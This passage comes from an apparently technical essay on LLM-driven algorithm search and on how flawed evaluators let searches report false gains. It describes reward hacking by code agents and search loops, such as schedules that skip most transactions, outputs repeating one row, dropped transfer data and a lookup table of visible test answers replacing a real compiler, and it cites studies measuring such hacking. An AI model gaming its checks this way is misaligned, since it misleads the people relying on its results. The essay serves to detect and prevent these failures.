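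Cloudcast, the more instructive failure, is the problem of copying data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The searches found a sensible strategy of sending the data once to a cheap intermediate region and copying it onward from there. This cost 31% less than sending the data separately to every destination, but the published human method was cheaper still. Yet Cloudcast meets all three of the group's conditions, since the code is small and a simulator can quickly calculate the cost of a transfer plan. Even with a score that reliably identifies better programs, a search may not produce one in 100 attempts.

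The October paper also included a task on compressing a language model's weights. After a 12-hour search, the compressed model was about the same size as the baseline but 14% worse at predicting text. The December set does not include this task. The tasks began as the students' own projects, and several came with a published simulator, so the success rate is weak evidence about performance problems in general.

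Two headline figures also change between versions. For expert placement, the October paper reports a fivefold speedup over a frontier lab's private code, from 19.6 milliseconds to 3.7. The December paper reports a 13-fold speedup, from 19.5 milliseconds to 1.51, but its summary of results still gives the fivefold figure, as does the summary in the group's later blog post. The 13-fold figure is the right one for the newer experiment, because the detailed case study gives the running times behind it. However, that figure describes one winning program. ShinkaEvolve, which found the program, scored below the human result on average with both models.

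For transaction scheduling, the October paper reports that the new schedules took 34% less time than those of the best published rule. The December paper gives 60% in one place and 34% in another. The scoring formula probably explains the difference. *CORAL* (2026) documents the score as 1,000,000 divided by one plus the schedule's length. If the December paper used the same formula, the human score of 2,725 means a length of 366, and the best AI average of 4,239 means a length of 235, which is 36% shorter. A 60% cut would need a score of about 6,800, and the reported averages and spreads rule that out for every run. So 60% is most likely the rise in the score, and 34% is the better figure for the time saved.

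### Testing the four reasons

A score that is easy to measure can improve without any gain in real performance. Databases use indexes, which are lookup structures that speed up some queries, and researchers often score a choice of indexes by the database's own estimate of how much work the queries will take. Cheng and colleagues compared two published methods on the TPC-H benchmark. The first cut the estimate by 49.7% and the second by 42.6%, but queries ran 8% slower with the first than with the second. The estimate is calculated as if every page of data were read from disk, when many are already in memory. A search guided by the estimate got stuck on changes that improved the estimate but didn't make queries faster, so the researchers switched to timing real queries.

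The multi-agent task went wrong in a similar way. An automatic annotator counted failures in the agents' work, including failures of verification, and more failures meant a lower score. When the researchers let the search change the make-up of the team, it removed the verifying agent. The new team completed 30% of programs successfully, compared with 40% for the starting system and 53% for an earlier evolved version.

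Even when an evaluator measures real running times, its designers must choose how to summarize them. The query-rewriting policy cut the average time on TPC-H by 82% but the median by only 13%, because most of the gain came from a few extremely slow queries. People waiting for those queries would benefit greatly, but others would hardly notice the change.

Evaluators can also lack checks that would be easy to write. The group's example of an easy check was whether a load balancer schedules every task. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) confirms that the public evaluator for transaction scheduling lacked this kind of check. As a result, a program that placed three of 300 transactions got the top score. The winning programs printed in the two Berkeley papers do order every transaction. Other researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In *Vulcan* (2025), evolved rules for managing a cache seemed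 to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, partly because the programs under-reported their memory use and the evaluator accepted those figures without verifying them.

Small code helps only if a person reads it. The winning programs averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with ShinkaEvolve, so reading one takes an afternoon at most, and it can be worth doing. On the congestion-control task, some of the longer programs that GPT-5 wrote for ShinkaEvolve contained memory errors. *AIChilles* (2026) describes an evolved transaction scheduler whose running time grows with the square of the number of transactions, while the original's grows linearly. The difference is hard to see on a small test workload, but a programmer reading the nested loops would probably notice it.

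Simulation is fast because a simulator leaves things out, and its results determine both a candidate's score and what the search tries next, as *SIRIS* (2026) points out. The real system can be far slower. To test one new caching rule in the PostgreSQL database, Cheng and colleagues would have had to recompile it (three minutes), load the data (30 minutes) and run the queries (another 30). At that rate, a search of several hundred candidates would take weeks. Slow evaluation doesn't always rule out a search, though. *Janus* (2026) describes searches limited to 70 and 200 real evaluations, in which a faster evaluator, improved during the search, chooses which candidates to test on the real system.

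### Is the number worth improving?

In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, fully accepts the group's argument about verifiers but disagrees about what follows from it. Brooker thinks that choosing the right problem separates good systems research from weak research, and that much academic work already lacks good problems. Researchers are often cut off from what users of these systems need, and coming up with a vision of the future is harder than improving a number. If AI makes improving numbers nearly effortless, Brooker fears the field could get "100x more papers and 10x less insight".

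The Berkeley group thinks AI search makes choosing a problem neither harder nor easier, but leaves researchers more time for it. The group also expects AI search to enlarge the field by letting people who aren't expert problem solvers contribute.

The group's own survey supports Brooker's view of where the bottleneck is. The 31 doctoral students who answered spent about 42% of their time designing and evaluating algorithms. If AI did both instantly, a research project would still take 58% as long, making research about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large gain, but research would still move far more slowly than the searches themselves. Brooker's objection means that someone planning a search should first ask who would benefit from a higher score, but it doesn't make the score any less accurate.

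### A test to apply before starting

Put together, the published conditions and the objections to them come down to six questions:

1. Would the people who will use the program accept the score as what they want, measured directly and not estimated?
2. Can a program decide whether any possible output is valid? If not, is there a way to restrict the candidates so that all of them are?
3. When the evaluator scores the same program several times, do the results differ by less than the gain that the researcher hopes for?
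4. Is the cost of one evaluation, multiplied by at least a hundred, affordable?
5. Do the workloads resemble those that the program will meet in use, and are there enough to keep some back for a final test?
6. Is the changed code small enough for someone to read the winner?

The first two matter most, because a longer search can't fix a wrong objective or a missing validity check and often makes the resulting errors worse. Noise can usually be reduced by repeating each measurement, but this makes every evaluation more expensive.

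A load balancer that shares requests among identical servers is easy to score reliably. Any server gives the right answer, so the validity check only has to confirm that every request goes to exactly one working server, and the score can measure how evenly the load is spread. Expert placement is harder to score because the researchers wanted both an even load and a quick way to calculate the placement. They gave the two goals equal weight in the score and admit that they struggled to choose the weights. A team with the same problem should settle the weights before the search starts, since the search will exploit whichever goal is easier to improve.

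A query optimiser fails on the second question if it may rewrite queries freely, but passes if it chooses among trusted rules and is scored on real query time. A rival tool that relied on the database's cost estimates predicted an improvement for one query and made it 19.6 times slower. Timing real queries makes evaluation slow, so Cheng and colleagues skipped rules that couldn't apply to a query and combinations that had already slowed similar ones. For the final test, they kept back a second version of each query that differed only in values such as dates or names, so the test is weak evidence about new kinds of query.

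A congestion-control rule decides how fast a computer sends data when the network is busy. Its validity is easy to establish because the rule affects when data travels, while the rest of the protocol determines what arrives. The score is much more doubtful. In the Berkeley task, it rises exponentially with throughput and falls in proportion to queue length, so one extra gigabit per second multiplies the throughput part by about 2.7. Weighting throughput and queueing differently could reverse the ranking of two rules. Random start times also change a rule's score from run to run, so each candidate needs several runs.

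The biggest problem is that the evaluator simulated only one workload, in which ten computers start sending to a receiver that is already busy. The most effective change was to make new senders start at a tenth of full speed, and the best program cut the average queue by 49% with almost no loss of throughput. That result is believable for a crowded receiver, but the same rule would probably slow down short transfers on a quiet network, a case the evaluator never tested.

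## Working out how much evaluator error a search can bear

A team that tests a few dozen programs can tolerate a check that wrongly passes one bad program in a thousand. A search that scores 10,000 candidates with the same check may produce mostly false discoveries. The error rate a search can bear depends on how rare real improvements are, how many candidates and runs the researcher compares, and whether anyone measures the winner again.

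### When real improvements are rare

Suppose a team writes 100 programs, of which ten are wrong, and its check passes every correct program and 0.1% of wrong ones. A wrong program would get through about once in every hundred such projects.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which only five are real improvements. The check passes all five, but it also passes 0.1% of the other 9,995, which is about ten. So about ten of the 15 accepted candidates are false positives.

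How accurate would the check have to be for 95% of accepted candidates to be real? If it wrongly passes a fraction f of the bad ones, it accepts five real candidates and 9,995f false ones, so

5 / (5 + 9,995f) = 0.95

This gives f ≈ 0.000026, or about one bad candidate passed in every 38,000. To be 95% sure the rate is that low, a researcher would have to run about 114,000 bad candidates through the check and see none pass. That isn't realistic, so the confidence has to come from understanding how the check works.

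Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive a general version of this limit. Let M be the share of candidates that are new, real discoveries, U the share that are invalid, and r the fraction of real discoveries that the evaluator passes. To keep the false share of new acceptances below c, the false-accept rate can be at most

r × M × c / (U × (1 − c))

The limit shrinks with M, and M falls as a search uses up the easy discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. If only one candidate in 10,000 were a real improvement, the limit would be one in 190,000, and the original check would accept ten false candidates for every real one.

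Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured something similar in mathematical reasoning. They had a model attempt problems repeatedly until an answer passed an automatic check, then asked human experts whether the accepted answers were correct. The experts judged 28% of them incorrect when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Language models acting as judges found about half as many errors as the experts, or fewer.

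### One exploit in forty runs

The calculation above assumes that false accepts occur at random. But many of them come from a single flaw in the evaluator, which may have no effect for most of a project and then let through every candidate that uses it.

Suppose each run of a search has a 5% chance of finding an exploit that outscores every legitimate program. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds such an exploit is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one run, 14% for three and 87% for forty. Because the exploit outscores every legitimate program, these are also the chances that an exploit tops the final table. To keep the risk below 5% over forty runs, fewer than one run in 780 would have to find an exploit.

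The 5% comes from *Evolution or Illusion?*, in which two of AdaEvolve's forty runs produced the transaction scheduler that skipped nearly all of its work. AdaEvolve's expected best score was 4,766 with one run and 21,277 with forty. It ranked first in the one-run comparison, ahead of rivals at 4,255 and 4,229, but probably only because of the exploit. If both bad runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

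Each run had 200 iterations, so roughly one candidate in 3,900 set off the exploit. Someone who tested the evaluator on 100 typical candidates would have had a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Oved and colleagues see running many searches as an advantage because it exposes flaws that a small study would miss. But this helps only if somebody inspects the winner, and an exploit that wins by 2% attracts far less suspicion than one that wins by a factor of four.

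A search can also replace a genuine solution it has already found with an exploit that scores higher. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write large programs, which they scored on visible tests during the search and on separate held-out tests afterwards. One search for a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search then produced a lookup table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

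### The luckiest of a thousand timings

Even an evaluator with no flaws can produce false discoveries if its measurements are noisy. Suppose 1,000 candidates all run exactly as fast as the original program, and the evaluator times each one once, with a random error of 3% (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of the 1,000 is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the best candidate looks about 10% faster even though it isn't. With ten candidates the illusory gain is 4.6%, and with 10,000 it is 11.6%. Because the illusory gain grows so slowly, noise of this size can't explain a program that seems twice as fast, but an apparent gain of 5% or 10% means very little until someone measures it again.

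Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours options with lucky errors. In their simplest example, the best-looking of three equally good options seems 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than they first thought. After a reader spotted a mistake in their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally published.

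Timing the winner again removes the bias. The first timing was the reason for choosing the program, so it probably contains a lucky error. The second played no part in the choice, so its error is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, and in the example the new timings show no gain on average. A single new timing can still easily be off by 3%, and averaging nine reduces that to 1%. This works only if the researcher chooses the winner before taking the new timings. Someone who re-times ten equally fast finalists once each and reports the best new result will again see an illusory gain of 4.6%.

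Noise also makes the search choose worse programs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the share of the best candidate's apparent lead over the average candidate that is real. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and measurement error has standard deviation e, that share is s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose candidates' true speeds vary by 1%, and repeated timings of the same candidate vary by 3%. If a researcher times 1,000 candidates once each, the best looks about 10% faster than average but is really 1% faster. If the researcher instead uses the 1,000 timings to test 111 candidates nine times each, the best looks only 3.6% faster than average but is really 1.8% faster. These figures assume that true speeds and timing errors both follow bell curves. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, one timing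 is enough to spot them, and trying more candidates helps more than repeating timings.

The optimiser's curse is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Exploits like the lookup table are a more serious case, because measuring them again with the same evaluator gives the same wrong score.

### What a bad parent does to the rest of the run

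A false accept can do more harm in a search loop than in ordinary testing because it can become a parent of later candidates. In the earlier search, ten of the 15 accepted candidates were false. If the system chooses parents evenly from those 15, two-thirds of the next candidates will descend from a false accept. If nine in ten of those keep the flaw, which is plausible when the model makes small edits, 60% of the next batch will pass wrongly, compared with 0.1% of the first.

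Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a related process, in which a system retrains its model on whatever the evaluator accepts. In their analysis, the advantage of accepted ideas over undiscovered ones multiplies every round, so the system may never find some good ideas that it could have found at the start. Pulling the model back towards a fixed starting point each round limits this, but the false accepts stay in the archive. Most search loops don't retrain the model, but they reuse accepted programs in prompts. Generating some candidates from the original program throughout the run would probably give similar protection.

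A lucky timing for a parent program causes a different problem, because its children are compared with an inflated score, which can make the search reject real improvements. Suppose a parent's recorded gain over the original program is 10% and its real gain is zero. A child that is really 3% faster than the original then needs a timing error of 7% in its favor to beat the recorded score, which happens about once in a hundred tries. If the evaluator times both parent and child afresh, the child wins about 76% of the time.

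Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. They studied it, and the inflated scores that cause it, in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. When the 16-question loops started from instructions that already worked well, scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while actual accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

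Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they couldn't tell whether it had made the loops miss any real improvements. Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting a new version reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher, and using one standard statistical test lost most of the available gain on one task.

Checking the result at the end was more useful. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and a late version on 64 questions the loop had never used, at about a tenth of the cost of the loop's own evaluations. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so confirming a small gain takes several hundred fresh questions. These experiments tested instructions, not programs, but program searches also keep whatever scores higher and reuse the same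 tests.

### When false rejects matter

False rejects mostly slow a search down. If the evaluator rejects half of the real improvements, the search needs about twice as many candidates to find the same number, but the extra candidates also produce more false accepts. With 20,000 candidates and the original 0.1% false-accept rate, the evaluator would accept five real improvements and about 20 false ones.

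Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system can eventually find every valid candidate in a finite set even if its check often rejects good ones. The system has to keep generating candidates it hasn't yet found, and each must have some minimum chance of passing. If the check always rejects a certain kind of program, more searching won't find one. Their theorem guarantees that the archive also stays free of bad candidates only if the check never accepts one.

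False rejects do more damage when a solution has to survive a long series of checks. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses programs that solve logic problems by exploring a tree of partial solutions and checking which branches to abandon. If the only path to a solution must pass 20 checks, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the path survives only 36% of the time. Wrongly keeping a dead branch only adds a limited amount of work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a related weakness in other searches, where wrong selections blocked the search more often when few of the available paths were valid.

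Algorithm discovery is similar when the search can reach a good program only through several intermediate versions, some of them slower than the original. However, the model can usually propose a rejected step again.

### How often proxy gains turn out to be real

Before SpecBench, the same team tried to measure how often searches improve a score without improving what the score stands for. They reported the results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. An agent proposed edits to a program, ran a public test and built on promising versions for 100 steps. The researchers also had a private test that the agent never saw. They used three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) and ran every combination of model, task and setting three times.

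The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. The public test, which served as the proxy, measured the speed of the kernel alone. For the private test, the researchers put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. They also used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of difficult problems such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the public test used a few problem instances and the private test used the full hidden set.

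The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public result but not the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a proxy gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. (In the abstract, the researchers call these figures the percentage of reward hacking. They are a different measure, which may be why 57.8% is lower than the 73.8% reported for runs of the same length.)

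The growing gap fits the base-rate argument, since a search tends to find the easy real gains early and has fewer left later. But more optimisation doesn't always make things worse. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and held-out results grew during longer searches with some strategies but stayed fairly flat with another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the workshop study's design to test a series of agents that had rewritten the code around their own models. Later agents hacked less than earlier ones, although the experiment doesn't identify which changes were responsible.

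The workshop study also tested a remedy the researchers call retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning. The evaluator stayed the same. The table shows the resulting hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
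|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two settings reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points, but one of them raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. It is hard to see why a 15% chance of review would help so much when 10% and 20% did nothing. Picking the best of four settings after seeing the results is also a small case of the optimiser's curse, so anyone who wants to rely on the 15% setting should test it again on new tasks.

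### Hacking or overfitting?

The study's definition doesn't separate hacking from overfitting. For ALE-Bench, the researchers write that hacking means overfitting the public instances, which can happen even when the scoring code has no flaws.

The KernelBench figure covers a wider mix. Some kernels exploit the test, for example by turning off calculations that training needs but the isolated speed test doesn't. But the study's definition of reward hacking also catches legitimate kernels that make little difference to training. If an operation takes up 2% of training time and a new kernel runs it twice as fast, training gets about 1% faster. If the measurement of training speed has a random error of 3%, it will show no gain about 37% of the time, and the study would count the kernel as reward hacking.

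The gap between proxy and real gains averaged 70% to 96% of baseline performance, depending on the model, which is too large for noise to explain most of it. Legitimate speedups of unimportant operations could explain more. When Zhao and colleagues later inspected programs from SpecBench, they found outright exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but failed when combined.

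So 73.8% is a poor estimate of how often agents exploit evaluators, but a better estimate of how often a faster kernel fails to speed up training. Someone who wants faster training will care about those failures whatever their cause.

### Is some distortion unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better evaluators can never completely solve the problem. They adapt a result the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 about employees, who tend to neglect the parts of a job their employer doesn't measure.

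They assume that quality has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI system responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. Let w be how much the user values an aspect and r how much the evaluation rewards it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the user's goals, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if a measured aspect were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Unmeasured aspects lose weight relative to measured ones, so they tend to get less effort than the user wants, and the result is worse than it could be.

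Suppose a user values speed and low memory use equally, but the evaluation measures only speed. Let both weights and the reward equal 1, let λ be 0.5, and suppose each kind of quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is 50–50, but the system splits it 80–20, which lowers total quality by 5%. With λ at 0.99, the loss is 29%. A search loop is probably nearer the second case, because which programs survive depends largely on the score, although a model's tendency to write sensible code counteracts this.

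The proof shows that some distortion will occur under these assumptions, but not how large the loss will be. Wang and Huang go further and claim that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain more tools. Every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with 100. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of quality that is measured falls towards zero.

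The loss doesn't necessarily grow as the evaluation covers less of what matters. Suppose the example had 98 more unmeasured aspects, with all aspects equally valuable and λ still at 0.5. The evaluation would cover 1% of what matters instead of half, but the loss would fall from 5% to 0.5%, because the system would still spend about 96% of its effort on unmeasured aspects. For the loss to keep growing, the pull of the measured aspects would also have to grow, and the proof doesn't establish that.

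Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single overall score can cover everything. They reply that one number gives feedback on only one dimension and leaves the rest uncontrolled. This is too strong. If the score is the user's true objective, such as the total bill for running a service, then improving it means balancing speed and memory exactly as the user would. The score needs to follow the true objective closely, however many numbers it consists of.

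They describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but they use the term for any neglect of unmeasured quality. A fast program that uses too much memory fits their definition even if it exploits nothing. Many actual exploits come from correctable bugs, such as the missing check behind AdaEvolve's scheduler. They also conjecture, without a complete proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself.

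They acknowledge that the argument fails when the evaluation covers every aspect of quality. They consider such complete coverage unrealistic for general AI, but it is normal for some of the problems that search loops work on. For example, once a circle packing is valid, only the sum of the radii matters. But a scheduler has to fit in memory and stay readable enough to maintain, as well as score well, so its designers need to decide before the search whether to measure memory use and readability too.

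## Checking that a candidate solves the stated problem

A validity check turns the problem statement into code, and the usual mistake is to leave part of the statement out. The missing part is often something obvious, such as the rule that a scheduler must schedule every job. A human programmer wouldn't break that rule, so nobody thinks to test for it. But a search tries thousands of programs, and if one scores better by skipping jobs, the search generates new programs from it.

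The remedy is to list every constraint in the problem statement before the search starts, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and to write next to each one the line of code that tests it. That line should compare the candidate's output with the task's input data, without relying on anything the candidate reports about itself.

*SpecEvo* (2026) describes expert placement as deciding how many copies to make of each "expert" in a language model and which slot on which graphics processor each copy occupies. The total number of copies is fixed, each processor has a maximum capacity, and the placement has to follow a fixed hierarchy of groups, nodes and processors. An evaluator could enforce all of those limits and still accept the program from the Berkeley searches that gave 97% of the experts zero weight, because none of those limits requires every expert to be present. Cheng and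 colleagues added that requirement after they saw the program.

Strict checks can also reject programs built on good ideas. According to *SpecEvo*, most of the expert-placement programs that its evaluator rejected had a sound policy for allocating copies but failed on details such as indexing or the type of a number. Rejecting them was right because they were broken, but an evaluator that also returns the exact error gives the model a chance to repair them.

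### Transaction scheduling without the transactions

The best-documented example of a missing constraint is in the public evaluator for transaction scheduling. A candidate receives a batch of database transactions and returns an order for running them, with the goal of minimizing the delays caused by transactions needing the same data. The evaluator simulates that order and measures the makespan, the time until the last transaction finishes. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), so shorter makespans score higher.

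The validity check tested whether the returned list was a permutation of the transaction numbers it contained, as Oved and colleagues explain in *Evolution or Illusion?*. Suppose there are five transactions, numbered 0 to 4:

- The list 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 passes, as it should.
- The list 3, 0, 3, 1, 2 fails, because transaction 3 appears twice.
- The list 3 passes, because a list with one item is a permutation of itself.

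The check used the candidate's own output to define a complete schedule. A correct check, which takes one line of code, sorts the returned list and compares it with the workload's list of transactions.

In the experiment, the evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions each. The table shows the best program that each of three search methods found in forty runs.

| Method | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
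|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 1,000,000 / 228 ≈ 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | about 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 1,000,000 / 47 ≈ 21,277 |

Of the three methods, the one with the lowest score is the only one whose best program scheduled every transaction. EvoX scored slightly higher than OpenEvolve with one run per method, but OpenEvolve scored higher with forty runs. OpenEvolve's best program from those forty runs left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload, though it completed the other two workloads. The table lists only each method's top program, so it doesn't show how the three methods would rank on complete schedules.

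Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended with a program that scheduled one transaction per workload, so a study with one or three runs would probably have missed the flaw. A score of 21,277 is also high enough to look suspicious, but OpenEvolve's 4,973 is only 13% above EvoX's score and would have looked like ordinary progress on its own.

The evaluator accepted incomplete schedules, and the published ranking includes them. The paper openly describes this problem. The researchers kept the official evaluator so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier work.

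The Berkeley group's printed programs don't use the flaw, but there is little evidence on whether other results benefited from it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report scores of 4,651, 4,566 and 4,651 for three runs of AgentDiscover, which correspond to makespans of 214 and 218. A better scheduler than EvoX's could reach 214, but so could one that was only as good and dropped about 20 transactions, judging by how much time OpenEvolve's program saved for each one it left out. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe checking outputs for completeness against the task data, which would rule out dropped transactions if they did so on this task.

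### One row, repeated

The second example comes from LLM-SQL, a task about running a language model on every row of a database table. The model can reuse earlier work when the text of one row begins in the same way as the text of the row before. A candidate therefore reorders the rows, and the fields within each row, so that as much text as possible matches. The share that matches is the prefix hit rate. Cheng and colleagues give the score as

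0.95 × prefix hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + running time)

(They call the two parts equally weighted, but in this formula the hit rate has 19 times the weight.) They also state the main constraint, that a candidate may change only the order of the table's rows and fields, not which ones it includes.

A table with four rows is enough to show what happens if the evaluator doesn't test this.

| Row | Product | Rating |
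|---|---|---|
| A | lamp | good |
| B | desk | good |
| C | lamp | poor |
| D | desk | poor |

Suppose all eight cells have the same length and the running time is close to zero, so the second part of the score is 0.05. In the original order, no row begins like the one above it, so the hit rate is zero and the score is 0.05. In the order A, C, B, D, row C begins with "lamp" like row A, and row D begins with "desk" like row B. Two of the eight cells match, so the hit rate is 0.25 and the score is 0.2875. No valid order does better, because each value appears in only two rows and no two rows are the same.

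Now suppose a candidate discards the table and returns row A four times. Every row after the first matches completely, so six of the eight cells match and the score is 0.7625. This trick would produce an even higher hit rate on longer tables, reaching 99.9% with 1,000 rows.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the real evaluator accepted a candidate that ignored its input and returned one long row repeatedly. That candidate scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering they found scored 0.737.

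To catch the trick, the check has to count how often each row occurs in the input and in the output and confirm that the counts match. Checking only the table's size would miss the trick, because the output still has four rows and two fields. Checking only that every returned row exists in the original would miss it too, because row A does exist. The check also has to allow for reordered fields, so it should compare each row as a set of labelled values, such as "product: lamp". Comparing rows as plain text would reject legitimate answers, and ignoring the labels would let a candidate swap a billing address with a shipping address.

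Nobody has shown that a published LLM-SQL result relied on this flaw, but one score is worth checking. In a test of different starting programs, Cheng and colleagues reached 0.7755, while the best score that the later study reached without exploiting the flaw was 0.737. The difference doesn't show that anything was wrong, since 0.737 is only the best that one team found. Running time also contributes up to 0.05 to the score, so a faster machine could account for the whole difference. Re-running the program with a completeness check would show within minutes whether it relied on the flaw.

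### When doing less scores more

In both examples, the score improves when the program does less of the required work. The same is true of almost any score that measures time or resource use, so the first constraint to test on performance problems is that the program does all the required work.

Cloudcast, the task of copying data between cloud regions, had the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues scored each candidate by the total cost of its transfers across ten network configurations. Data that a program never sends costs nothing, and one candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but the researchers had let it rewrite the whole file. They recommend restricting the model to small edits in the part it is meant to change. This makes such programs less likely, but it doesn't check that all the data reaches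 every destination. An evaluator could check this by taking the lists of destinations and data partitions from the task and confirming that a route carries each partition from the source to each destination.

In a task on cleaning up noisy signals, the score rewards a filter whose output is smooth and correlates with the true signal, but the evaluator never checked the output's length. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a candidate that returned only two samples and scored 0.9259. Two samples are too few to oscillate, and they correlate perfectly with any other two that move in the same direction. The true signal itself scores only 0.727, because it oscillates and the score penalises oscillation. The researchers added a length check but left the scoring formula alone, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. A filter that smooths too much can therefore still score higher than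 one that recovers the true signal exactly.

| Task | Constraint that the evaluator did not test | Invalid output compared with honest output | Did a published result rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Every transaction appears | Score 21,277 against 4,386 | Yes, the ranking in *Evolution or Illusion?*, which discloses it |
| LLM-SQL | The rows are those of the input | Score 0.994 against 0.737 | Not shown |
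| Expert placement | Every expert has a copy | High load balance with 97% of experts at zero weight | No, Cheng and colleagues found and fixed it |
| Cloudcast | Every destination receives all the data | Cost 90% lower | No, the published results were worse than the human method |
| Signal filter | The output has the required length | Score 0.9259 against 0.727 for the true signal | Not shown |

### Rejecting or penalising

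When a check finds a broken rule, the evaluator can reject the candidate or lower its score. Rejection is safer, but Cheng and colleagues recommend a low score because an invalid program may contain a useful idea. A penalty also indicates how far a candidate is from being valid.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used both methods when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a square grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. AlphaEvolve tried to minimize a score equal to the number of tiles plus a penalty. The penalty was infinite if any tiles overlapped. Otherwise, it was the sum, over all rows and columns, of the difference between the number of uncovered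 squares and one.

A finite penalty works only if it exceeds what a candidate gains by breaking the rule. In the tiling problem, removing a tile that covers a single square reduces the tile count by one but leaves an extra gap in one row and one column, so the score still gets worse by one.

If the transaction evaluator had added one unit to the makespan for every missing transaction, OpenEvolve's program would have scored about 245 and AdaEvolve's 343, both worse than the 227 of EvoX's complete schedule. But a candidate could still improve its score by dropping a few transactions that each delay the others by more than one unit. A penalty can therefore guide the search, but the final reported program should have a penalty of zero.

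### Rounding errors and tolerances

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so rounding can make two circles that touch exactly appear to overlap very slightly. A check with no tolerance would reject some perfect packings for this reason. Many checks therefore allow overlaps of up to some small amount ε, which candidates can use as extra space.

In the standard problem with 26 circles, if the check allows overlaps of up to ε, a program can add ε/2 to every radius and raise its score by 13ε. The gain is 0.000013 when ε is 0.000001, which hardly matters, but it is 0.0013 when ε is 0.0001. In the forty-run comparison by Oved and colleagues, EvoX's expected best score was 2.6360 and AdaEvolve's was 2.6358, so the larger gain would be more than six times the difference between them. Ishibashi and colleagues report that their system Vesper beat both AlphaEvolve's packing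 and the best human one, but such a record is meaningful only if the margin is larger than the tolerance could have produced.

For circles, exact arithmetic removes the problem. Every number that a computer stores in this way is exactly equal to some fraction, and standard software can add and multiply fractions without rounding. The distance between two centres involves a square root, but the check can avoid it by comparing squares. Two circles don't overlap if

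(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

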